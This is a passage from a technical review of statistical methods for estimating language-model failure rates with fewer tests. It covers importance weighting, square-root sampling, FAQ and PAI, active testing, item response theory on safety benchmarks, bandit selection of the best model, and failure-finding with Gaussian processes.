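Suppose the target has a 1% chance of failing each of 900 prompts and a 50% chance of failing each of another 100. Its average failure probability over the bank is 5.9%. If the evaluator spends 36% of the tests on the 100 uncertain prompts, the target will fail about 18.6% of its tests. Running more tests in the same proportions doesn't correct the overestimate, because the plain average converges to 18.6%.

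Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias, as in the first section's example of uneven testing. Let qⱼ be the probability that the next test uses prompt j. Random testing would make it 1/N, so the evaluator counts each result 1/(Nqⱼ) times:

θ̂ = (sum of yⱼ/(Nqⱼ) over the n tests)/n

In the example, each uncertain prompt comes up 3.6 times as often as it would under random testing, so a failure there counts as 0.28 of a failure. A failure on one of the other 900 prompts counts as 1.40. The weighted estimate then averages 5.9%. The same weighting method works for any policy that gives every prompt a known, nonzero probability. Prompt j comes up with probability qⱼ and adds yⱼ/(Nqⱼ) when it does, so its expected contribution is yⱼ/N.

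The evaluator can also weight the prediction errors instead of the raw results, which extends the additive correction from the previous section to chosen tests. Each test then gives its own estimate of the failure rate:

one-test estimate = mean prediction over the bank + (yⱼ − fⱼ)/(Nqⱼ)

The final estimate is the average of these. When qⱼ = 1/N, the correction is the same as before. The table shows the four possible one-test estimates in the example when the predictions equal the true failure probabilities.

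| Prompt tested | Result | Share of tests | One-test estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 900 | Fail | 0.6% | 144.7% |
| One of the 900 | Pass | 63.5% | 4.5% |
| One of the 100 | Fail | 17.9% | 19.9% |
| One of the 100 | Pass | 17.9% | −8.1% |

Their weighted average is 5.9%. Most of the spread comes from the first row, a rare failure that the predictions made unlikely.

### The square-root rule

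If the predictions equal the true failure probabilities, the one-test estimate has variance

(1/N²) × sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/qⱼ over the bank

and dividing by n gives the variance of the final estimate. The best policy is the set of qⱼ that minimises this sum while adding up to 1. Raising qⱼ slightly lowers the sum at a rate of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/qⱼ². If that rate were higher for one prompt than for another, the evaluator could gain by moving some probability to the first. At the optimum the rates are therefore equal, which means that

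qⱼ is proportional to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Wu and colleagues prove that no other policy does as well when the probabilities are known, and that the best policy stays the same throughout testing. The square root is the standard deviation of a single result. It is 0.5 for a prompt that the target fails 50% of the time, 0.3 for a 10% prompt and about 0.1 for a 1% prompt, so the evaluator should test each 50% prompt about five times as often as each 1% prompt. The 100 uncertain prompts have a combined score of 50 and the other 900 have a combined score of 89.5, so the uncertain prompts get 36% of the tests.

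| Method | Variance per test | Random tests that match 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests, plain average | 0.0555 | 100 |
| Random tests, predictions added | 0.0339 | 164 |
| Chosen tests, raw results weighted | 0.0231 | 240 |
| Chosen tests, predictions added | 0.0195 | 285 |

With 100 tests, selection reduces the standard error from 2.4 to 1.4 percentage points. This gain depends entirely on some prompts having more uncertain outcomes than others. If the target had a 5.9% chance of failing each prompt, the rule would be equivalent to random testing. The rule is also suited only to estimating a failure rate, and an evaluator who wants to rank models or find new failures would choose different prompts.

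### What happens when the predictions are wrong

In practice the evaluator has to use predicted probabilities instead of the true ones. Wrong predictions don't bias the weighted estimate, but they can make it less precise than random testing would. If the prediction errors vary just as much on the 900 supposedly safe prompts as on the other 100, the policy above gives a variance 29% higher than choosing prompts at random and making the same corrections.

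The usual protection is to mix the policy with random testing, so that no prompt is very unlikely to be tested. In this example, choosing half of the tests at random reduces the penalty from 29% to 9%. When the predictions are right, it raises the variance per test only slightly, from 0.0195 to 0.0213.

The choice of uncertainty score also matters. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) presents a general method for estimating averages and other quantities by combining predictions with chosen tests. The method goes through the bank in a fixed order and randomly tests or skips each item, with a higher chance of testing where a predictive model is less certain. For pass-or-fail results, the uncertainty score is 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of failure. The score is 1 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 1%. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data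 and protein structures, the method could use over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

This score falls much faster than the square root as failures become rare. Using it in the example would put 85% of the tests on the 100 uncertain prompts and give a variance per test of 0.0555, exactly that of a plain average of random tests. The equality holds because, when no failure probability exceeds 50%, the policy is proportional to pⱼ and the variance formula simplifies to θ(1 − θ), where θ is the average failure probability. Choosing prompts this way therefore cancels the whole gain from the predictions. Mixing in 50% random testing lowers the variance to 0.0205, close to the best possible. If most prompts in the bank are unlikely to cause failures, the evaluator should probably use the square-root score, or at least mix in a lot of random testing.

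Later papers treat bad uncertainty scores as the main weakness of active statistical inference. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that such scores can produce overly noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the framework brittle when the scores are noisy. Their method learns how to turn the scores into sampling probabilities, choosing the lowest-variance policy from a class of smooth ones. They tested it on medical images, social science data and proteins, so its value for evaluating language models is unknown.

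### Factorized Active Querying

Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) is the method behind many of the results from Wu and colleagues in earlier sections. It uses the factor model both to predict results and to choose the next prompt. For a new target, the evaluator does the following:

1. Fit the factor model to the historical results and start the target as a typical historical model.
2. Give every prompt two scores. One is the square-root score at the current prediction. The other measures how much the test would improve the factor model's estimate of the target's failure rate.
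3. Mix the two scores into a sampling policy, and give every prompt a minimum probability.
4. Draw a prompt, run the target on it, and record the one-test estimate, using the prediction and sampling probability from before the run.
5. Update the target's vector with the result and return to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, average the one-test estimates and calculate the confidence interval.

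The second score is necessary because the square-root rule assumes that the probabilities are known, while early in a run the evaluator is still learning them. It estimates the drop in the variance of the predicted failure rate:

dⱼ = wⱼ(vⱼᵀΣg)²/(1 + wⱼvⱼᵀΣvⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the prompt's vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the target's vector, and wⱼ = fⱼ(1 − fⱼ). The vector g is the average of wⱼvⱼ over the bank, which measures how strongly the predicted failure rate depends on each factor.

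In the earlier example with a mathematics factor and a writing factor, suppose that 80% of the prompts are mathematics and 20% are writing. Before any tests, every prediction is 50%, so the square-root score is the same for every prompt. The variance of the predicted failure rate is 0.17. One mathematics test would reduce it by 0.08, to 0.09, while one writing test would reduce it by only 0.005, to 0.165, because far fewer prompts depend on the writing factor. Each mathematics prompt therefore gets a learning score 16 times as high as each writing prompt.

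The weight on the learning score starts near 1 and falls to zero over a chosen fraction of the budget. The method also raises the mixed score to a power that starts near zero and grows at a chosen rate, so the earliest prompts are sampled almost uniformly. A share τ of the sampling is uniform. Wu and colleagues choose the fraction, the growth rate, the final power and τ by running the method on historical models as practice targets and looking for the narrowest intervals. If those models have empty cells, the evaluator has to fill some of them first, and the reported budgets don't include these extra tests. A final power of 1 and a τ of 0.05 worked well in most of their experimental settings.

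The estimate stays unbiased even though each result changes later predictions and choices of prompt. At every step, the prediction and the policy depend only on results the evaluator already has, so the next one-test estimate equals the bank rate on average, whatever the earlier results were. Cross-fitting is not needed to keep a result from influencing its own prediction, because each prediction is made before the result it is compared with.

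The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ̂/√n, where σ̂² is a variance estimated mainly from the squares of the weighted errors. It relies on a version of the central limit theorem for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones, and is accurate only with many tests. Wu and colleagues also calculated an interval guaranteed to hold for any number of tests. With 1,200 tests and τ = 0.05, that interval extends 157 percentage points to each side of the estimate, so it is useless for a failure rate, which must be between 0% and 100%.

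This is because the guarantee has to allow for the largest possible weight. With τ = 0.05, a prompt's sampling probability can be as low as a twentieth of 1/N, so one surprising result can count 20 times. Narrowing the guaranteed interval to ±3 points would take about 3.3 million tests, whereas a standard guarantee of the same kind gives ±3.9 points for a plain average of only 1,200 random tests. An evaluator who needs a guarantee without approximations is therefore much better off with random testing, at least until someone finds sharper bounds for chosen tests.

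### How much FAQ saves

Wu and colleagues sorted their 4,400 models by release date, used the older half as historical models and treated each of the newer 2,200 as a target. They divided the 21,600 questions into a bank of 12,032 from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro and a bank of 9,574 from five other benchmarks. They tested budgets from 2.5% to 25% of a bank and repeated every evaluation 100 times.

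The first section reported effective sample sizes four to five times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best alternative. Those figures come from runs with a complete history. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 chosen tests gave an interval as narrow as 7,515 uniformly sampled ones, although the weak uniform baseline inflates that comparison. The alternatives either used each question's average historical result as its prediction or made no predictions. They chose questions uniformly, by the square-root score, or by the score of Zrnic and Candès. None of them learned about the particular target, so the advantage of 1.8 to 2.4 times reflects both learning about the target and choosing questions.

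FAQ's advantage shrinks when the history is incomplete, but it still clearly beat the alternatives with 12% to 42% of historical cells filled. The researchers also damaged the history of the five-benchmark bank in more realistic ways. The table gives the effective sample size as a multiple of uniform sampling's, with 2.5%, 7.5% and 12.5% of the bank tested.

| Damage to the historical results | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | Best alternative at any of these budgets |
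|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest half of the historical models missing | 3.32 | 3.59 | 3.58 | 2.23 |
| 5% of results flipped at random | 3.85 | 4.30 | 4.36 | 2.28 |
| Largest model family missing, targets all from that family | 2.54 | 3.31 | 3.57 | 2.02 |

The last row comes closest to testing FAQ on an unfamiliar target. FAQ lost some efficiency but still learned useful patterns from other families. In a related analysis, the researchers sorted targets by how well the factor model predicted their results before any tests. The multiple was 2.64 for the worst-predicted quarter of models and 5.43 for the best-predicted quarter. Even for the worst quarter, the initial predictions were right 66% of the time, so these targets weren't very unusual. For a model with a new kind of failure, the patterns FAQ learned from other models could be much less useful.

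In the cold-start experiment on GPQA, FAQ's effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. FAQ beat alternatives that had 0.1% of the historical GPQA results at eight of ten budgets. But the researchers tuned FAQ's settings on 443 other models that they assumed they could test on GPQA. An evaluator with a completely new benchmark would have to use default settings, which might reduce this modest gain.

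Coverage was close to the intended 95%, and less than one point below it at the smallest budgets. An average over 2,200 models could hide intervals that are too narrow for the newest or strongest ones, so Wu and colleagues also plotted coverage against release date and against accuracy, with 7.5% of the bank tested, and found no systematic trend in either plot. This is good evidence that the age of the historical results doesn't invalidate the intervals, although 7.5% of these banks is still 700 to 900 tests on questions that models often fail.

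In an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its effect, the researchers kept the factor model but replaced FAQ's selection with the test-or-skip procedure of Zrnic and Candès. FAQ gave narrower intervals when the budget was below about 10% of the bank, but the older procedure did better by a similar margin at larger budgets. Once the factor model has learned most of what it can about the target, concentrating tests on a few prompts mainly adds variance through uneven weights. The best version of the older procedure at high budgets was close to uniform, with τ = 0.75, while FAQ's tuning often selected τ = 0.05.

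FAQ can also waste runs by drawing the same prompt twice. Even with uniform probabilities, about 11% of draws would be repeats if the number of draws were a quarter of the number of prompts in the bank, and repeats are more common when the policy concentrates on some prompts. When Wu and colleagues excluded tested prompts but kept the same formulas, the estimate became biased and coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets, because the weights no longer matched the actual probabilities of the draws.

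### Testing each prompt at most once

A follow-up paper repairs the formulas. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, use the real results for prompts already tested and predictions only for the others:

one-test estimate = (results so far + predictions for untested prompts)/N + (yⱼ − fⱼ)/(Nqⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the probability of drawing prompt j from the untested prompts. The estimate is again unbiased for any budget. The paper calls this new version PAI. It was more efficient than the version that allows repeats on both banks of language-model questions.

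PAI was also more efficient than test-or-skip at every budget on five of seven datasets. One explanation is that test-or-skip leaves the number of tests to chance. If the target fails more often than predicted on every prompt, all the prediction errors have the same sign. If the evaluator also samples prompts in proportion to the size of their errors, every weighted error is identical, so a fixed number of tests gives nearly the same estimate each time. Under test-or-skip, the estimate still varies because the number of tests does.

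In this idealised setting, the variance ratio is approximately 1/(1 − b²), where b is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of their sizes. If the positive errors add up to 80 and the negative ones to −20, b is 0.6 and test-or-skip has 1.56 times the variance. In the experiments, PAI's advantage over test-or-skip tended to be larger on datasets with more one-sided errors. Errors may often be one-sided for new models, since a model that is generally better or worse than its predecessors will differ from the predictions mostly in one direction.

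PAI compared less favourably with simpler methods. It beat uniform sampling at every budget on five of the seven datasets and lost at every budget on the other two, one of chemical compounds that might inhibit HIV and one from a survey about online scams. Against a method that made the same kind of predictions but chose its tests uniformly, PAI won on four datasets and lost on those two and a third, a collection of software samples that might be malware. Wu and colleagues left out an eighth dataset, where positive results were so rare that the intervals were unreliable.

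Updating the predictions during the run explains most of these differences. On the three datasets where PAI lost to uniformly chosen tests, a single update typically made the predictions for the remaining items worse. When Wu and colleagues froze PAI's initial predictions, it beat uniformly chosen tests on all three. On the language-model banks, updates improved the predictions, and PAI lost its lead when the predictions were frozen. Much of its advantage there seems to come from learning about the target during testing. The square-root example leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the evaluator already knows the probabilities.

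These diagnoses relied on complete results that an evaluator wouldn't have in advance. But an evaluator whose matrix is mostly filled can treat some historical models as targets and check whether updating and selection help before using any of the budget. The check is less informative if the real target differs greatly from the historical models.

The follow-up's variance formula for the uniform baseline includes the extra variance described in the first section. For a model that gets 90% of answers right, the baseline has ten times the variance of a simple average if correct answers are scored as 1, but only 1.11 times if failures are scored as 1. Large multiples over this baseline for accurate models are therefore a poor guide to how many runs a method would save.

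### Active testing and LURE weights

A separate line of work, called active testing, was developed for cases where running the target is cheap but finding the correct answer to each prompt is expensive, for example because an expert has to provide it. A second model, the surrogate, estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct. The evaluator uses these estimates to calculate the target's expected loss on every prompt, then samples prompts in proportion to that loss. Loss can be any measure of error, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

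Each prompt gets at most one test, so the weights have to account for the shrinking pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, first built a plain estimator in which every term is unbiased on its own, and then a levelled version with lower variance, LURE. If qₘ is the probability of the prompt drawn at test m, its loss gets the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

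and the estimate is the average of the weighted losses. In a bank of 1,000 prompts with a budget of 100, a prompt that had five times the average chance of coming first gets a weight of 0.28. One that had a fifth of the average chance gets 4.6.

When the evaluator chooses prompts at random, the plain estimator counts the first of the 100 results 1.099 times and the last 0.901 times, even though only their order distinguishes them. LURE levels all the weights to exactly 1, so it matches the ordinary average.

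The original form of active testing took too much compute for language models. It retrained the surrogate after every label and ran the target on the whole bank, which an evaluator may be trying to avoid. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) removes the need for both steps. Its surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it stays fixed afterwards. The surrogate can also replace the target when the evaluator calculates expected losses, so the target has to run only on the chosen prompts. If the correct answers are already known, as they are for most benchmarks, the evaluator can sample prompts in proportion to the surrogate's loss. A historical model's row of results could serve a similar purpose.

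Berrada and colleagues tested this mainly on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging the sentiment of financial news, separating subjective from objective sentences, and recognising hate speech. The typical error was 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target with 70 billion. Active testing did badly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the film reviews.

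These results are hard to carry over to failure rates for two reasons. The loss was logarithmic, so it depended on how much probability the target gave to the correct answer, not just on whether it passed. The researchers also measured the median squared error over repeated runs, which is barely affected by the occasional very large errors that heavy weights tend to produce. To help an evaluator judge a single run, they estimate its error by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. This method has no theoretical guarantee, and its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

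### Choosing groups instead of single prompts

LURE can lose its advantage over uniform sampling when the target writes out full answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two versions of LURE on four benchmarks with 100 tests. One measured the surrogate's uncertainty about each word, and the other its uncertainty about the meaning of its answer. Neither beat uniform sampling. They explain that the surrogate is often confident about prompts on which the target is not. Such prompts are rarely sampled, but get a very large weight when they are.

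Their alternative assigns probabilities to groups of similar prompts:

1. Run the surrogate ten times on every prompt and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies.
2. Put prompts with no variation in one group, and divide the rest into four groups of equal size by amount of variation.
3. Give each group a share of the tests proportional to Nₕ(√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75). Here Nₕ is the number of prompts in the group and pₕ is how often, on average, the surrogate gave its most common answer.
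4. Test random prompts within each group, and average the group results in proportion to group size.

Without the added 0.75, this would be the square-root rule applied to groups, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. The constant keeps the number of tests per prompt similar across groups. Because the square root lies between 0 and 0.5, no group can get more than 1.67 times as many tests per prompt as another. If the 900 and 100 prompts in the earlier example were two groups and pₕ were each group's true failure probability, this formula would send 14% of the tests to the 100 uncertain prompts. The variance per test would be 0.0271, compared with 0.0339 when each group gets tests in proportion to its size and 0.0195 for the full square-root rule.

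The gains were moderate. The table shows how many tests each method needed for the same squared error.

| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Grouped sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving of 22.9% is equivalent to an effective sample size about 1.3 times that of uniform sampling. The uniform baseline here is an ordinary average, so the weakness in the FAQ comparison doesn't apply. In a comparison on MMLU-Redux, dividing the prompts into groups reduced squared error by about 9%, and giving the groups unequal shares of the tests brought the reduction to 16%. An ideal allocation based on the true spread within each group reached 17%. Small differences between these figures may be noise, because with 100 tests the practical rule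 appeared to beat the ideal one by five points.

Grouping suits an evaluator who has no historical matrix but can run a cheap model on the whole bank. All four benchmarks have answers that software can check, and Liu and colleagues say that open-ended answers remain difficult. Safety prompts are also a problem because a surrogate that refuses a dangerous request ten times out of ten shows no variation, so the prompt joins the group that looks safest, even if the target complies with it.

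### Adding predictions to active testing

LURE uses the surrogate only to choose prompts, while FAQ also uses its predictions in the estimate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. For each prompt, they take the difference between the surrogate's prediction and its average prediction, scale it, and subtract it from the loss. They apply the LURE weights to the remainder and choose prompts by its root mean square, rather than its expected absolute value, because the remainder is unknown in advance. If the predictions are the true failure probabilities and the evaluator subtracts the difference in full, the policy for pass-or-fail results is proportional to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + m²), where m is the average prediction. This approaches the square-root rule only when m is small.

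As with random tests, the scaling factor λ determines whether predictions help. The paper suggests setting λ to 1 for a good predictor and 0.5 for a doubtful one, or estimating it and updating the estimate during testing. Updating λ slightly biases the failure-rate estimate, but the bias disappears as the number of tests grows. On images and tables of numerical data, the method was more accurate than earlier forms of active testing and reached its intended coverage with fewer labels.

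Wu and colleagues' follow-up comparison included a method that uses updated predictions to choose prompts but fixed predictions in the correction. PAI, which updates both, was more efficient at nine of ten budgets on MMLU-Pro and at eight of ten on the other bank of language-model questions. The method with the fixed correction was more efficient at every budget on the malware, HIV and scam datasets, where updates had made PAI's predictions worse. Fixing the predictions in the correction limits the damage from bad updates, but it also loses much of the gain when updates make the predictions more accurate.

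## Adaptive testing to rank models, predict outcomes or find failures

The sampling policies in the previous section are all meant to estimate the target's failure rate. An evaluator may instead want to measure a trait such as refusal strictness, identify the best of several models, collect failures for developers to fix, or predict results on single prompts. These goals need different tests, and results gathered for one can be misleading when reused for another.

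In this invented example, each prompt has a discrimination from a two-parameter item response model and a predicted chance that the target fails it.

| Prompt | Discrimination | Predicted chance of failure | Information about ability | Square-root score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

To measure the target's ability, the evaluator should run prompt A, which is 16 times as informative as B. Under the square-root rule for failure rates, the evaluator would run A and B equally often. Someone looking for failures would run C. To find the best model, the evaluator also has to decide which model to test next.

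### Measuring a latent trait

Prompts for the short safety tests described earlier were chosen by their information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how precisely a result estimates the target's ability. This is the square of aP(1 − P), the rate at which the chance of passing rises with ability, divided by P(1 − P), the variance of a single result.

An adaptive test applies this formula in a loop:

1. Start with the ability of a typical historical model.
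2. Run the untested prompt with the most information at the current ability estimate.
3. Update the estimate with the result, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Information adds up across prompts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With 25 prompts of discrimination 1.5 that the target fails half the time, the standard error is 0.27. If the target fails each prompt only 1% of the time, the standard error is 1.34. An adaptive test of a very safe model therefore works well only if the bank contains prompts hard enough that the model fails them fairly often.

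The share of failures in such a test is not an estimate of the failure rate. The rule is designed to pick prompts that the target has an even chance of failing, so a model that fails 5% of the bank and one that fails 40% might both fail about half of their tests, because the safer model gets harder prompts. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this, because the rule always runs the most informative prompt and every other prompt has zero probability of being chosen.

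The evaluator can predict the failure rate from the ability θ by averaging σ(aⱼ(bⱼ − θ)) over the bank, where bⱼ is the difficulty of prompt j. This prediction is uncorrected and has the same kind of bias as the average of a completed row.

Ability estimates and failure rates can rank models differently even after the evaluator has tested every prompt. In the two-parameter model, the estimated ability depends on the results only through the sum of the discriminations of the prompts that the target passed. Suppose two targets each fail ten prompts, but the prompts that the first fails have a discrimination of 2 and those that the second fails have a discrimination of 0.5. Their failure rates are equal, but the first target gets a lower ability estimate. A prompt that reveals a dangerous failure with little connection to general strictness will tend to have a low discrimination, so failing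 it hardly affects the ability estimate.

### Adaptive tests on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this kind of test on six safety benchmarks. Most count a safe response as a pass, but in WMDP, which asks about biology relevant to weapons, a correct answer counts as unsafe. They repeatedly held out ten models at random, fitted the item response model to the others, and ranked the ten by their estimated abilities. They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the safety scores from the full benchmark.

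The table shows how many prompts the adaptive test needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of randomly chosen prompts.

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts in full | Prompts used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
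| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Spagliardi and colleagues report that their adaptive test needs 99.9% fewer prompts on AIR-Bench and 80% to 95% fewer on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafety and WMDP. These figures compare the adaptive test with running the whole benchmark, which is a weak baseline. On AIR-Bench, 38 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.93, a reduction of more than 99% without any item response model. On SafetyBench, about 556 random prompts gave a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test was still below that at 3,000. The adaptive test stayed better than random selection for longer on WMDP and Anthropic Red Team, where random selection needed more than 200 prompts to match it.

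The adaptive test clearly beat random selection on SimpleSafety, even though discrimination varies less there than on the other five benchmarks. The researchers had expected adaptive selection to help most where discrimination varies a lot, because a few prompts then provide most of the information, but the results only partly supported this.

A fixed test can do almost as well as an adaptive one. One method builds the test by repeatedly adding the prompt that most reduces the standard errors of the historical models' estimated abilities. With six prompts on AIR-Bench, the correlation was 0.88. An evaluator can run the same six prompts on every model, which makes the results easier to compare.

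Many models score close to the maximum on these benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models respond safely to more than 95% of prompts, but their estimated abilities range from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues see this wide range as extra resolution among the safest models, and note that models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of ability.

Much of that gap probably comes from the change of scale, because the log-odds of the two scores, 3.1 and 6.9, already differ by 3.8 without an item response model. A score of 0.999 on 1,000 prompts means a single failure. The 95% interval for the underlying failure rate is therefore about 0.003% to 0.56%, which corresponds to log-odds between 5.2 and 10.6. Item response theory can spread out the safest models' scores, but ranking those models reliably would still require observing more failures.

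### Measuring several abilities at once

All of these tests assume a single safety ability per benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to other attacks, and a factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggests that there are at least two safety traits. With several abilities, the information from a prompt is a matrix instead of a single number, and the evaluator has to decide which uncertainty to reduce first.

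Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, answer this with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses observations to make a particular estimate as precise as possible. Their model has one general ability and several more specific ones. They select the prompt that most reduces the total variance of the predictions for all the prompts they want to predict. In the notation of earlier sections, its score is

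sⱼ = wⱼ vⱼᵀΣMΣvⱼ / (1 + wⱼvⱼᵀΣvⱼ)

where M is the sum of vvᵀ over those prompts. FAQ's learning score has the same form, with ggᵀ in place of M, because FAQ reduces the variance of the average prediction.

The difference matters in the earlier bank of 80% mathematics prompts and 20% writing prompts. FAQ's learning score is 16 times as high for a mathematics prompt as for a writing prompt, while Krumdick and colleagues' score is only four times as high. An error on a writing prompt hardly changes the overall failure rate, but it counts as much as any other error when the goal is to predict every task.

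The researchers tested the method on their own matrix of 65 models by 109,564 prompts from 163 tasks. The average prediction error on 112 tasks that the new model had not attempted was below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen prompts, and below 6 after 128. The additional prompts improved the predictions only slightly, so much of the remaining error probably comes from skills specific to one task or from random variation in the held-out results.

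Krumdick and colleagues also account for the cost of each prompt. A prompt from one task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. Dividing each prompt's score by the average number of tokens that historical models used on it cut the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. This could also help in safety tests that mix short questions with long agent tasks. But the researchers left reasoning models out of their main analysis, and the tasks mostly measure correctness. An average error of 6 or 7 points is also too large for estimating failure rates of a few percent.

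### Finding the best model

A developer choosing between 100 candidates needs to know which is best, and has little use for a precise failure rate for the 84th. Bandit algorithms, named after slot machines, address this by testing promising candidates more often. Zhou and colleagues adapt one called UCB-E, which gives each model an optimistic score:

score = pass rate so far + √(a/number of tests)

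Here a controls how much the algorithm explores. With a = 1, a model that has passed 60% of 100 tests scores 0.70, and one that has passed 52% of 25 tests scores 0.72. The algorithm tests the second model next, because it could still turn out to be better. The number of tests needed to rule out a model is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its gap from the best model. A model 20 points behind needs about a hundredth as many tests as a model 2 points behind.

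UCB-E chooses the model and then picks a prompt at random. Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, uses matrix completion to choose both:

1. Test a random 5% of the cells.
2. Fit 64 factor models with one factor each, leaving out a different random part of the results each time.
3. Score each model by the average of its completed row, plus a bonus for disagreement among the 64 fits.
4. Take the model with the highest score and test it on the prompt where the fits disagree most.
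5. Refit and repeat from step 3.

They tested both algorithms on six matrices with 103 to 205 candidates, which were either different models or different instructions and settings for one model. On AlpacaEval, they also ran a version without GPT-4 Turbo, which judges the responses and clearly performed best. On that version, both algorithms always found a best model after filling 8% of the cells, whereas non-adaptive methods needed 80% to 90%. Matrix completion avoided filling about another 10% of the matrix when the candidates performed similarly, but plain UCB-E needed slightly fewer cells when the best candidate was easy to identify.

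UCB-E-LRF doesn't correct its predictions, which could be risky in a bandit algorithm. If the factor model underestimates the best candidate, that candidate may get few further tests, so the evaluator collects little evidence of the mistake. The disagreement bonus gives some protection, but 64 fits of the same kind of model can all make the same wrong prediction.

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) adds the missing correction. Its algorithm, PULSE, chooses models as UCB-E does but uses the factor model to estimate their pass rates. Each test gives a one-test estimate like PAI's, with predictions scaled by a weight λ between 0 and 1. These estimates are right on average even when the predictions are wrong, so a strong candidate no longer looks weak just because the factor model underestimates it. Single estimates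 are very noisy, so PULSE averages all the estimates for each model. It also sets λ before each new result comes in, and lowers it when the predictions have been poor.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on the matrix that Wu and colleagues had compiled, using the older half of the models as history. The main comparisons used 1,000 newer models, the best of which was 1, 2 or 3 points ahead of the runner-up. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to find the best model with 95% probability. A version that treated the predictions as real results did worst at every budget, behind even UCB-E, which makes no predictions.

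That uncorrected version has no disagreement bonus and picks prompts at random, so it is not UCB-E-LRF. When Zhou and colleagues removed the same features from their algorithm, it did much worse on their hardest matrix. The comparison is therefore good evidence for correcting the predictions when prompts are picked at random, but it doesn't show that PULSE beats UCB-E-LRF. PULSE doesn't select prompts for how informative they are, though its designers suggest adding this in future work.

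Random prompts give PULSE a usable error guarantee. If the one-test estimates have a variance of at most 0.15, its formula guarantees an error below 3 points with 95% confidence after about 1,400 single tests. FAQ's guarantee after 1,200 chosen tests was ±157 points. For PULSE's guarantee, the evaluator needs to know an upper limit on the variance and fix the number of tests in advance.

In a bandit algorithm, the number of tests each model gets depends on the results, which biases the estimated failure rates. Suppose a model fails on half of all prompts, and an evaluator drops it if it fails its first test and otherwise runs one more. The observed failure rate is 100% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, so it averages 62.5%. Dropped models tend to look worse than they are, while winners tend to look better. If ten models all have a failure rate of 20%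 and each gets 100 random tests, the best-looking one will show a rate of about 14% on average. An evaluator who wants to publish the winner's failure rate should estimate it again with new random tests.

### Finding failures

Developers often need examples of failures more than they need a failure rate. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses one statistical model, a Gaussian process, both to find failures and to estimate their rate. The model gives every prompt a predicted failure score and an uncertainty, and specifies how the scores of any two prompts vary together. When earlier models have results on the same prompt bank, ProEval calculates the average scores and covariances directly from those results. For a new bank, it estimates them from the wording of the prompts.

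For example, suppose historical models failed two prompts 30% of the time each. The scores have a variance of 0.20 and a covariance of 0.15, and single results add noise with a variance of 0.05. If the target fails the first prompt, its predicted score on the second becomes

0.30 + 0.15/(0.20 + 0.05) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.72

and the variance of that prediction falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

ProEval estimates the failure rate by averaging the predicted scores over the bank, a technique known as Bayesian quadrature. It tests the prompt that would most reduce the variance of this average. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, that reduction doesn't depend on the test's result, so the evaluator can choose all the prompts in advance and run them in parallel.

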